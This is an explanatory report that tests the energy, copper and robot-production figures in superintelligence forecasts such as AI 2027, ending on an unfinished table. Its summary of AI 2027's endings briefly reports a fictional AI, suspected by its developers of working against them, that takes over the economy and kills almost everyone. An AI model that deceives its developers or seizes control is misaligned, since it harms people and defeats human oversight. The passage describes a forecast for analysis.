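# Energy and raw materials needed for the industrial growth in superintelligence scenarios

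## What is being compared, and in what units

Several forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, end with robots building robots in factories that double their output at least once a year. If that happened, the inputs that might run out first include electricity and the fuels or solar panels needed to produce it, steel, aluminium, copper and a number of rarer metals. Statistical agencies and industry bodies publish yearly output for all of them, so anyone can compare such a forecast with past output to see which input would have to grow fastest.

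A narrative AI scenario is a forecast written as a dated story that follows one possible path month by month, with numbers attached to the events. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, and tried to make it as concrete and quantitative as they could. They warn that their forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and the industrial part of the story falls later than that. In one of its two endings, AI runs special economic zones, where governments waive red tape, and plans the factories built there. The zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and by 2030 factories and solar panels are spreading over the prairies and icecaps. Nobody can look up what a future AI will want, but the industrial claims can be checked against physical quantities such as the mass of a robot and the power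 a factory needs.

In *AI 2027*, the robot economy (the factories, mines, power plants and robots that AI runs with little or no human labour) might copy itself in under a year if there are enough raw materials. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates about a year for the early doublings, but leaves out resource limits for simplicity. Neither source establishes whether there would be enough raw materials for this growth.

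Tonnes and kilowatt-hours suit the question better than money does. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does not convert its growth estimates into GDP, because machines that make everything, including more machines, would drastically change the prices that any conversion relies on. An early example of the physical approach dates from 1945, when the economist Wassily Leontief used tables of what each industry buys from every other to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

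### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a machine uses or delivers energy, and energy is power multiplied by time. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts of power. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours of energy. Since a year has 8,760 hours, a 100 GW load running all year uses 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 gigawatt-hours, or 876 TWh.

World electricity demand was 31,779 TWh in 2025, up 849 TWh from 2024. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) takes these figures from Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by an energy think tank. A constant 100 GW load would equal 2.8 per cent of that demand, slightly more than the whole world added in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* reports a different series, from the Energy Institute, in which generation grew by about 940 TWh. The two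 growth figures differ by roughly a tenth, which gives some idea of how precise comparisons of yearly growth can be.

Nameplate capacity is the most a power plant can deliver, and the capacity factor is the share of that maximum it delivers on average over a year. Solar's average output can be far below its nameplate capacity. The world added 647 GW of solar capacity in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Ember*, and solar generation rose by 636 TWh, according to PV Tech's *Global solar generation met three-quarters of new power demand in 2025*. At full nameplate output all year, 647 GW would produce 5,668 TWh. The actual rise was 11 per cent of that. This is a rough estimate, since panels installed in December 2025 added almost nothing to the year's total while panels from late 2024 added most of a year. Still, at 11 per cent, a steady 100 GW would take about 890 GW of panels, nearly 40 per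 cent more than the world installed in a record year, plus batteries for the night.

The same correction applies to *AI 2027*. A box for 2026 compares 33 GW of AI demand with 1.34 TW of American generating capacity and gives AI's share as 2.5 per cent, which is a share of nameplate capacity. If the data centres ran at full power all the time and American power plants averaged 40 per cent of their nameplate capacity (a round number, for illustration), AI would use about 6 per cent of the country's electricity.

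### Yearly output, in-use stock and what is in the ground

Mine output is a flow, measured in tonnes per year, while the in-use stock is the total tonnage of a material in existing buildings, machines and goods. *Copper* (Flanagan 2026), the United States Geological Survey's annual data sheet, puts world mine output in 2025 at 23 million tonnes. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that calculates how fast an automated economy could grow, puts all the copper ever mined at about 800 million tonnes and treats nearly all of it as still in use. That stock equals about 35 years of mining at the 2025 rate, so doubling it in one year would require about 35 times the current mine output.

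"Nearly all" is probably too high. USGS (2026) lists waste disposal sites among the future sources of minerals, so some of that copper has left service. A stock of 600 million tonnes would give 26 years, which hardly changes the result. The choice of output figure does matter. Flanagan also gives refinery output, 29 million tonnes, but refineries process scrap as well as ore. Scrap moves copper from an old use to a new one without adding to the total, so mine output is the right figure for a stock that has to grow.

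Metals accumulate in buildings and machines, while fuels are used up. The world had extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil by the end of 2024, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* attributes about a third of it to building today's capital stock. The rest went to transport, heating and similar uses. Doubling the world's buildings and machines would therefore take only part of that oil again, but running the doubled stock on the same fuels would take twice as much fuel each year.

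Reserves are the part of a deposit that companies could mine at a profit today. Resources also include known deposits that are not yet worth mining and deposits that geologists only infer. For copper, Flanagan gives reserves of 980 million tonnes and, as of 2015, identified resources of 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered resources of 3.5 billion. Dividing reserves by annual mine output gives 43 years, but this does not show when copper will run out, because reserves have grown even as mining continued. Reserves stood at about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Mines have since produced 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were more than 3.5 times the 1970 figure. USGS compares reserves to a working inventory, which mining companies develop only as far as their business needs.

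Repeated doubling uses up an inventory of this kind quickly. If the stock starts at 800 million tonnes, the first doubling requires mining another 800 million tonnes, which today's reserves cover. The second requires 1.6 billion, for a running total of 2.4 billion, more than all identified resources. The third requires 3.2 billion, and the running total of 5.6 billion exceeds identified and undiscovered resources combined. Reserves did grow to meet demand after 1970, but that growth was spread over 54 years.

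Some published totals also include material that has already been mined. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives identified copper resources as roughly 2.1 billion tonnes, which matches the total in Flanagan that includes 600 million tonnes of past production. The unmined part is 1.5 billion tonnes.

### Doubling arithmetic

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024 (2¹⁰). The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the continuous yearly growth rate. Output that doubles every year therefore grows by 100 per cent a year, or at a continuous rate of 0.69. Writers on this subject use both conventions, so it helps to check which one applies to a given number.

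Lithium and rare earths show how fast real industries have grown. World lithium output rose 48-fold, from 6,100 tonnes in 1994 to an estimated 290,000 tonnes in 2025, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). It doubled about every five and a half years, growing about 12 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The true pace was slower, because the 1994 figure leaves out the United States, then the dominant producer. Rare earth output rose from 64,500 to 390,000 tonnes over the same period, doubling about every twelve years. Both industries benefited from large new markets.

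If output doubles every year, each year's output is about equal to the total from all earlier years. A forecast that overstates the first year's output tenfold is then off by 3.3 doublings, so output reaches each level a little over three years later than forecast. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, which models the transition from today's economy, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of GDP into the automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1 per cent. The smaller investment is 130 times less, or about seven halvings, so a seven-year delay is consistent with a doubling time near one year.

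### Robots only, or the whole economy

The reference case is production of one million robots a month at the end of 2028, doubling every year afterwards. There are two ways to count the energy and raw materials this expansion needs, and they give very different answers.

The robots-only count covers only the robots and the factories that assemble them. *How quickly could robots scale up?*, from 80,000 Hours, does this count by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kg each, or 135 million tonnes. A robot weighs about 80 kg, so if car factories could turn half that tonnage into robots, they would make around 840 million a year, which 80,000 Hours rounds up to a billion. The reference case starts at 12 million robots a year, just under one million tonnes. Even if that doubled every year, annual robot output would weigh less than annual car output for seven years.

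Scaling up robot production looks harder when measured in parts than by weight. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares each component of a humanoid robot with present world supply. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful. But the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint, would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if every reducer went into robots. The reference case needs 24 times that at the outset, if its robots are humanoids of this design. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could plausibly rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, and they mostly set aside the possibility that robots would speed up the building of robots. The shortage is real, but new machine shops could relieve it without new mines.

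The whole-economy count assumes that mines, mills, power plants, buildings and machines double along with the robots. Forethought's reason for counting this way is that a single robot probably could not copy itself, so a whole set of factories has to replicate, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The two counts are compared below. The electricity figure for the robots uses a draw of about 1 kW each, from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. The electricity and copper figures for the robots both leave out the assembly plants.

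| Input | Robots only: first year of the reference case | Whole economy: one doubling | World in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 105 TWh a year to run 12 million robots | Another 31,779 TWh a year | Demand grew by 849 TWh |
| Copper | Under 1 million tonnes, even if the robots were solid copper | About 800 million tonnes | Mines produced 23 million tonnes |
| Factories | About 24 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas | Every factory, mine, mill and power plant again | No comparable total |

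If only the robots are counted, the expansion would take an eighth of one year's growth in electricity demand and less than a twentieth of the copper that mines produce in a year. If the whole economy is counted, one doubling within a year would take 37 times the world's 2025 growth in electricity and 35 times its 2025 mine output of copper. Much of the disagreement about these scenarios comes from mixing the two counts. Some people look at the weight of the robots and conclude that materials are no obstacle, while others add up the copper in the world's buildings and conclude that even the first million robots are impossible.

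The narrow count is fair at first, because in *AI 2027* the robots initially come out of converted factories and the new zones trade with the ordinary economy. Once the robot economy has grown as large as the human one, it has to find its own materials and energy, so the whole-economy count fits better. Even then, that count is probably too high. The fastest-growing automated economy, as Binder describes it, makes machinery, materials, energy and factories but few consumer goods, so it doesn't need to double the world's houses and shops.

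Binder also points out that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. This figure and the 35 years of copper measure different things. The 35 years is a measure of how far mines would have to expand before they could supply a yearly doubling. Mining's share of output matters most once mines have grown in step with the rest of the economy, so someone who accepts Binder's figure can still think that the first few doublings would be slow.

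### The order of the check

The check compares the growth a scenario requires with the fastest growth that known production methods allow. Economists call this limit the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in making more of itself. The required growth is calculated from the number of robots and the amount of power in the scenario, and the date by which they must exist. A scenario that requires growth above the limit must specify what new technology would make it possible, even if raw materials are plentiful.

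The next step is to pick historical comparators, industries that grew quickly under pressure, and work out their doubling times as for lithium above. Then, for each input, one multiplies the number of units built by the material intensity (the mass of a material needed per unit, such as tonnes of copper per megawatt) to get the demand, and compares that demand with the latest year's output and with the fastest that output has grown. The last step is to rank the inputs, with the binding input, whose supply limits growth first, at the top. The ranking needs a date because inputs fall short at different times. In the reference case, reducers fall short in the first year, and copper only later, when mines and power grids have to double too.

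## Reading the quantities out of the scenarios

The two endings of *AI 2027* split in October 2027, when a committee overseeing OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, votes on whether to keep using an AI that the company's researchers suspect of working against them. In the race ending, the committee keeps it running. AI then takes over the economy, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee decides against this, and OpenBrain shuts the AI down and builds a more transparent successor that stays under human control. Robots and factories multiply quickly in both endings.

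The table lists each ending's physical claims in date order. "Stated" means the text gives a number. "Implied" means a reader can work out a rough number using an outside figure or two. "Missing" means the text gives nothing to calculate from.

| Ending | Date | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2028 | The US and China set up SEZs, and most new factory capacity goes into building more capacity | Missing: number, area and output of the zones |
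| Race | End of 2028 | The zones produce a million new robots a month | Stated |
| Race | End of 2028 | The zones would double in about a year if truly autonomous, and faster because they trade with the human economy | Stated, except that the faster time is only implied |
| Race | Late 2029 | Robots and factories overcrowd the zones, and new ones open around the world | Missing: area, number of factories |
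| Race | Early 2030 | The robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean | Missing: area |
| Race | Early to mid-2030 | Factories and solar panels cover prairies and icecaps over about three months | Implied, once one assumes an area |
| Race | By 2035 | Trillions of tons of material have gone into space | Mass stated, energy implied |
| Slowdown | February 2028 | A tenth of American car factories might make 100,000 robots a month | Stated |
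| Slowdown | Mid-2028 | Projected output reaches a million robots a month | Stated |
| Slowdown | October 2028 | Exponential growth in robots and factories continues | Missing: growth rate |
| Slowdown | 2029 | Robots are commonplace and fusion power has arrived | Missing: number of robots, power capacity |
| Slowdown | 2030 | People begin to settle the solar system | Missing: mass, energy |

None of these claims comes with a figure for energy. Earlier in the story, AI data centres worldwide reach a peak of 38 GW in 2026, and Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that one Chinese site draws 4 GW during 2027. Those figures cover only data centres and stop just before the factories start to multiply. There is no tonnage for steel, copper or any other metal. The only mass given in either ending is that of the material launched into space.

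### What the scenario counts as a robot

The slowdown ending has more detail about the robots. The million units a month in *AI 2027* include humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment, and many of the new machines are stationary, closer to machine tools. The mix greatly affects the total weight, since twelve million vehicles a year at 1.5 tonnes each would weigh 18 million tonnes, while the same number of 80 kg humanoids would weigh just under one million.

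The type of robot also changes how much of the car industry the robot makers would need. American factories build about a million cars a month, so the claim that a tenth of them could make 100,000 robots a month assumes one robot for every car they give up. At that rate, making a million robots a month would take every car factory in the country. But if factories could make the same weight of robots as cars, the tenth that builds 100,000 cars a month could make almost 1.9 million 80 kg robots. If most of the units are humanoids, the target requires a modest weight of material but is hard to meet because precision reducers, a type of small gearbox, are in short supply. If most are vehicles and heavy machines, it requires far more metal but fewer of these gearboxes.

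In both endings, human workers in 2028 fill the factories and build alongside robots, while AIs tell them through phones, cameras or augmented-reality glasses how to install each piece of equipment. The one-year doubling time describes what the zones could do if they were fully autonomous, which they are not at that date.

### Why the authors expect a doubling time of about a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks and redirected raw materials from consumer goods to weapons. They imagine the same conversion with superintelligences managing the whole process, and guess that it would go about five times faster than in the war. As partial support they cite a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in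 about a tenth of the usual time. They take the remark "with a massive grain of salt" and write that they would otherwise project much faster growth.

Converting existing factories, as in wartime, helps explain how production could reach the first million robots a month, since the buildings and many of the machines already exist. A robot economy that keeps doubling soon runs out of factories to convert and has to build new ones. The argument for that stage is based on a comparison of weights: a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year.

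One estimate of how quickly a factory can produce its own weight in goods uses Tesla's Shanghai factory, which has 4.5 million square feet of floor and makes 750,000 vehicles a year. At about two tons each, those vehicles weigh 1.5 million tons. The estimate has no figure for the factory's weight, so it assumes the factory weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. On that assumption, the factory weighs about 590,000 tons and makes its own weight in cars in under five months. The factory probably weighs less than that, because a skyscraper needs stronger supports.

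The weak point is that a car factory mostly assembles things. Its steel, battery cells, glass and chips come from other plants, which a count for the whole economy has to include. On the Shanghai numbers, the whole chain, from mine to finished car, could weigh 2.5 times as much as the assembly plant and still produce its own weight in a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not estimate the weight of the chain, so the comparison shows that a one-year doubling is conceivable for assembly but leaves the question open for everything else.

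The paper then argues that a doubling time of one year might be far too slow. Plants and insects often double in weeks, and bacteria in hours, and engineers would not have to pack a whole factory into one self-contained organism as evolution does. Its most extreme example is a new kind of algae that doubles twice a day and covers the world's oceans in two months. Living things prove that rapid self-copying is physically possible. But algae build themselves mostly from the carbon dioxide and water around them, while factories need steel and copper, which first have to be mined and smelted. The example is therefore better evidence about some future biological technology than about the factories of 2029.

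Kokotajlo and Lifland write that economic growth in their story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (about 32 times) within a few years. If the present economy doubles every twenty years, as they assume, the faster economy would double every seven to eight months. This fits their statement that trade makes the doubling time shorter than a year. They expect trade to help most early on, when the human economy has plenty for the zones to buy or cannibalise, and to help less as the robot economy outgrows its suppliers.

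### The footnote on raw materials

Kokotajlo and Lifland say twice in this argument that the robot economy would double this fast if it did not run out of raw materials. In a footnote they write, "We don't think it would run out." They expect the zones to depend on human mines at first. By the time the zones need more than those mines can supply, millions of superintelligences would have found new deposits and invented better ways to exploit them, such as robots that strip-mine the seabed and new chemical processes that extract more from ordinary ore. The main text adds that the factories would have built huge numbers of mining robots and solar panels ahead of time, and another footnote mentions fusion as a possible source of energy.

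These are plausible directions for research, and known deposits can grow when miners look for more, as copper reserves did after 1970. The footnote addresses whether the material exists and whether someone could learn to extract it, but the harder problem for a yearly doubling is speed. Mines have to open and smelters have to start up before there is metal for the next batch of factories, and the scenario gives no estimate of how long either would take with superhuman planning. Consistent with this, the few people who still trade with the robot economy in 2029 in the race ending include some who find old, unused equipment and sell it for scrap, so metal is apparently still worth paying humans to collect.

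### Where the story moves faster than its numbers

Some of the images in the race ending would require a much faster expansion than one doubling a year. *AI 2027* describes solar panels on the prairies and icecaps but gives no area. If they covered a million square kilometres, about the size of Egypt, their nameplate capacity would be about 200,000 GW, given that modern panels have about 200 watts per square metre. That is about 310 times what the world installed in 2025. At the 11 per cent average output used earlier, the panels would produce around six times the electricity that the world used in 2025.

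In the story, this takes about three months. If panel factories were still producing at the 2025 rate at the end of 2028, their output would have to double about every six weeks to reach that pace by the spring of 2030. Even a tenth of the area would require output to double about every nine weeks.

The ocean is a similar case. At one doubling a year, the zones would build roughly 24 million robots between the end of 2028 and the spring of 2030. Spread over a tenth of the ocean, that is about one robot per 1.5 square kilometres. Floating factories could take up much more room than robots, but "filled" still suggests something closer to the algae example than to the car factory.

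The claim that trillions of tons are launched by 2035 is less far-fetched if the material doesn't come from Earth. Escaping Earth's gravity takes at least 17,400 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so launching one trillion tonnes would take about 550 times the world's 2025 electricity demand. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that the AI could take the material from Mercury or from asteroids instead. Mercury's gravity is weaker, so launching the same mass from there would take about 80 times the 2025 demand. If the robot economy used electricity at the world's 2025 rate at the start of 2030 and doubled its use every year, it would have used about 45 times the 2025 demand in total by the start of 2035. Launching two trillion tonnes from Mercury would take about 160 times the 2025 demand, so the robot economy would be about two doublings short even if it used all its electricity for launches. Launching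 from asteroids would take less electricity.

The stated numbers and the images therefore imply different growth rates. The numbers are the better basis for testing the scenario because the authors argued for them.

### Newer scenarios

The newest scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which appeared in July 2026. It recommends, rather than predicts, a deal between the US and Chinese governments that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Semafor, the group, which Kokotajlo leads, now wants the two countries to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research.

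The plan still includes substantial industrial growth. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes its main limits. The participating countries confine AI-run industry to SEZs, monitor it, and let robot and computer chip production grow at most fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Companies want more robots than the cap allows, and a permit for each robot costs around $200,000.

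A fourfold increase every year is a doubling every six months, twice as fast as the one-year doubling in *AI 2027*. Since the permits are expensive, the plan evidently assumes that robot production would grow even faster without the cap. The whole economy grows more slowly than robot production. American output rises by a little over 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling about every 14 months, and Rodriguez and Cox also describe roughly one doubling a year in their introduction to an interview about the plan. A footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement has world GDP growing "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. The reader suspected a typing error, and the footnote's next sentence, where average real wealth also rises by about 200 times, suggests that the intended figure was 200-fold. That would mean doubling about every 16 months for ten years.

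The reviewer finds these growth rates too high and guesses 30 to 60 per cent a year, under weaker restrictions than the plan's. At those rates output would double every 18 to 32 months. Neither side's argument depends on materials. The quoted limits are given in robots, chips and dollars, which cannot be converted into tonnes or terawatt-hours without further assumptions.

In *Android Dreams*, a scenario about the robot industry, the delay comes from installing robots rather than mining the materials for them. One company, Waytek, finds that fitting robots into real workplaces takes as long as solving the AI problem. Chinese suppliers gain an advantage through Wright's law, the observation that the cost of making something falls by a steady percentage each time production doubles. The scenario uses 20 per cent, which would cut the cost of a robot to about a fifth of the original over seven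 doublings. This helps in judging demand, but it applies to price, and a robot that costs a fifth as much may still contain the same amount of copper. Once raw material makes up most of the remaining cost, further doublings stop making the robot much cheaper.

### What the authors now say about the dates

In November 2025 the authors added a note to *AI 2027* to correct a common misreading, explaining that they do not know when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, will arrive. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. A scenario based on the most likely year will tend to place events too early if delays are more likely to be long than short.

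By July 2026, the AI Futures Project had a new scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. That is roughly two to three years later than in *AI 2027*, where it arrives by the end of 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending. The 2030 date is part of a story and should not be read as the group's median forecast.

If the factories also come two years later, output would reach a million robots a month at the end of 2030, and output at the end of 2035 would be a quarter of the original figure. Mines and power companies would have two more years to expand, but most of these industries usually grow by a few per cent a year, so the extra growth would meet only a small part of a requirement that doubles annually.

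### The reference case

The reference case takes its starting output, doubling time and dates from the race ending. That doubling time is for the whole economy of the zones, so applying it to robot production assumes that robots remain the same share of that economy. Continuing it to 2035 is also an extrapolation, because the race ending has no production figures after 2028.

| End of | Robots built per year, at that date | Robots built since the end of 2028 | Weight of a year's output at 80 kg each | Weight at 1.5 tonnes each |
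|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 12 million | – | 1 million tonnes | 18 million tonnes |
| 2030 | 48 million | 52 million | 4 million tonnes | 72 million tonnes |
| 2032 | 192 million | 260 million | 15 million tonnes | 288 million tonnes |
| 2035 | 1.5 billion | 2.2 billion | 123 million tonnes | 2.3 billion tonnes |

The second column gives the production rate at a single moment. While the rate climbs from 12 to 24 million robots a year during 2029, the factories build about 17 million robots. By the end of 2035 there would be one robot for roughly every four people alive today, if none had broken down.

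The reference case is not extreme by the standards of the newer scenario, where governments deliberately hold robots back. Even there, the American cap of 80 million robots in 2032 is almost a third of the 260 million that the reference case has built worldwide by then. Robot production in the reference case also doubles more slowly than every seven or eight months, the pace implied by the growth figure in *AI 2027*. If production had doubled at that pace from the end of 2028, it would reach about 26 billion robots a year by the end of 2035, 17 times the reference figure.

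If each robot draws 1 kW, the 52 million built by the end of 2030 would use about 455 TWh a year, roughly half of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025. The 2.2 billion built by the end of 2035 would use about 19,000 TWh a year, or 60 per cent of world electricity use in 2025. Both figures are for the robots-only count and leave out the assembly plants.

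## Calculating how fast an automated economy could double

The one-year doubling time in the reference case comes from a story, so it needs an independent check. One check is to calculate how soon a robot earns back its cost. Another is to calculate, from national statistics on what every industry buys and owns, how fast all industries could grow together if they put their whole output into expansion. Both methods give a doubling time near one year, but both assume that machines can do all the work production needs, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

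### The payback estimate

Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the physical work, and robot factories build more robot factories. Finally, machines built at the scale of molecules (nanotechnology) might copy themselves in days or weeks. The doubling time of about a year applies to the start of the robot stage.

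Better direction of human workers probably could not raise output tenfold without a lot of new equipment. American construction firms work about 40 hours a week, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, so running their sites around the clock would yield at most 4.2 times as much from the same machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* reports that a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity makes roughly 50 per cent more per unit of input than the average one. If every building site improved that much, the combined gain would be 6.3-fold. Power plants already run for the equivalent of 140 hours a week, so running them nonstop would add only 20 per cent. A tenfold rise would therefore require many new power plants within a few years.

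For the robot stage, the payback method calculates how long a robot must work to pay for another one. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour produces about $263,000 of value a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If production required only robots, and their owners reinvested all the income, the number of robots would double in about a month.

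Robots also need machine tools, buildings, roads and power lines, which cost far more than the robots do. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts the productive capital of American industry, including public roads and water systems, at about $34 trillion, or roughly $225,000 for each of the country's 150 million or so workers. A robot and one worker's share of this capital would cost about $255,000, or nearly a year of the robot's earnings. Continuously reinvesting those earnings would double the stock in about eight months. This is a rough illustration, not Forethought's own calculation. It leaves out wear, which would slow the doubling, and the profit that the machines earn, which would speed it up. But it shows why estimates of the doubling time are near a year even when a robot can earn back its own price in weeks.

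Payback estimates depend on today's wages and prices, which full automation would drastically change. A method based on the quantities that industries need from each other avoids this problem.

### Input-output tables and the balance equation

An input-output table shows, in each column, what one industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of its product. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the answers to build the tables, the latest of which cover 2017. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

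Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, wrote both the article cited above and the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. His calculation starts from an equation that accounts for everything the economy makes in a year:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment and buildings. B is the stock of equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so B(dx/dt) is the new capital needed for growth. The last term, c, is household consumption. Exports are zero because the modeled economy does not trade.

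To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate, g. Then dx/dt equals gx, and the equation becomes:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains of each product after replacing what production uses up and what wears out, and the right side is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. A value of g that makes the two sides equal for some mix of industries is called an eigenvalue. The Perron-Frobenius theorem implies that only one such mix has a positive output in every industry. The value of g for that mix is the Von Neumann growth rate.

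A small example shows how this works. Suppose an economy has two industries, one making materials and the other making machines. Each unit of materials takes 0.1 units of materials to make, and each machine takes 0.4. For every unit of yearly output, the materials industry needs 1.5 machines in place and the machine industry needs one. A tenth of all machines wear out every year. The fastest-growing mix looks like this:

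| | Materials industry | Machine industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per year | 40 units | 90 machines | – |
| Materials used up | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Machines in place | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Machines worn out per year | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The two industries use all 40 units of materials. Of the 90 new machines, 15 replace worn-out ones and 75 join the stock of 150, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in 1.4 years. If more of the machines were in the materials industry, some materials would go unused, and if fewer were, the machine makers would run short.

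If both industries ran their machines for twice as many hours, they would need half as many machines for the same output, and the growth rate would rise to 1.1. The rate would more than double because the same yearly wear would be spread over twice the output. If poorer ores forced the materials industry to use twice as many machines, the rate would fall by a third, to 0.33, because most of the machines are in the other industry.

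### Binder's inputs and results

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* applies this equation to 398 American industries and adds one that makes robots and one that sells computing. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it runs almost nonstop. For the computing needed to replace human thought, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. At the central value, an eight-chip server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers.

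Growth also depends on how many hours factories run. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could make in an emergency, with staff on site at all hours but normal stops for maintenance. Binder calls this emergency utilization. His upper limit is a plant that runs all 168 hours of every week, and he expects a robot economy to fall between the two. The table adds one cost at a time.

| Cost added | Growth rate per year, emergency utilization | Doubling time | Growth rate per year, 168 hours a week | Doubling time |
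|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

Robots and computing slow growth only slightly at these prices. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in their cost would make no significant difference, but his table in *Part 1* shows a larger effect. At emergency utilization, the tenfold increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, which lengthens the doubling time from 11 to 18 months. Carlsmith's range for computing needs is so wide that a tenfold error is quite possible.

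The allowance for mining and fuel may be too small for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. In Binder's calculation, replacing them entirely with solar panels and four-hour batteries at projected 2030 costs lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.45, while replacing them with nuclear power lowers it to 0.50. These rates do not yet include construction delays.

In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent today, and construction nearly 20 per cent, compared with 5. All the rates in the table are for an economy that already has this mix. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, reaching this mix takes several years.

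### Construction delays and consumption

The steel and concrete in an unfinished factory produce nothing, although they could have gone into something that was useful sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* models this delay in an economy with a single industry as g = k·e^(−gL), where g is the growth rate, k is the growth rate without delays, and L is the delay in years. If k is 0.8 per year, a one-year delay lowers growth to 0.49. With the same delay, doubling k to 1.6 raises growth only to 0.75. Long delays therefore reduce the benefit of every other improvement, and they matter more the faster an economy could otherwise grow.

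The table assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because materials arrive gradually during a project, the average delay is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months. Structures make up about half of all capital in the calculation, so even a two-year delay for structures, with none for equipment, still leaves the rate at 0.49, down from 0.79.

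The last row of the table uses the Ramsey rule, under which a society that weighs consumption now against consumption later grows at (r − ρ)/η. Here r is the Von Neumann growth rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A ρ of about 0.1 and an η of about 1.5 roughly reproduce Binder's results. Under these assumptions people reinvest a little over half of what they could. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, so reinvesting this much would still be a major change.

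Binder expects competition to keep consumption down. If two countries start at the same size and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have twice the output of the second after two years. The right row of the table depends partly on who is in charge. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI that controls the factories has little reason to make consumer goods, so the rates without consumption fit better. In the slowdown ending, people remain in charge and would presumably want some of the output, so doubling times of 1.2 to 2.2 years fit better.

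### Why the published rates differ

Binder has published growth rates from under 0.2 to about 2 a year, depending on the set-up. In his article, for example, he writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That implies a rate of about 0.83 with full reinvestment, well above 0.59, so the 20-month figure evidently leaves out most of the delays and extra mining costs.

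*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives much higher rates because it allows production methods to change. The earlier parts keep every industry's methods as they were in 2017, when labour was expensive. If labour became almost free, companies could drop offices, payroll departments and driver cabs, and run every plant nearly as well as the best ones. They could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Finally, they could use more labour and fewer machines, as factories did in 1947.

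| Source | Set-up | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
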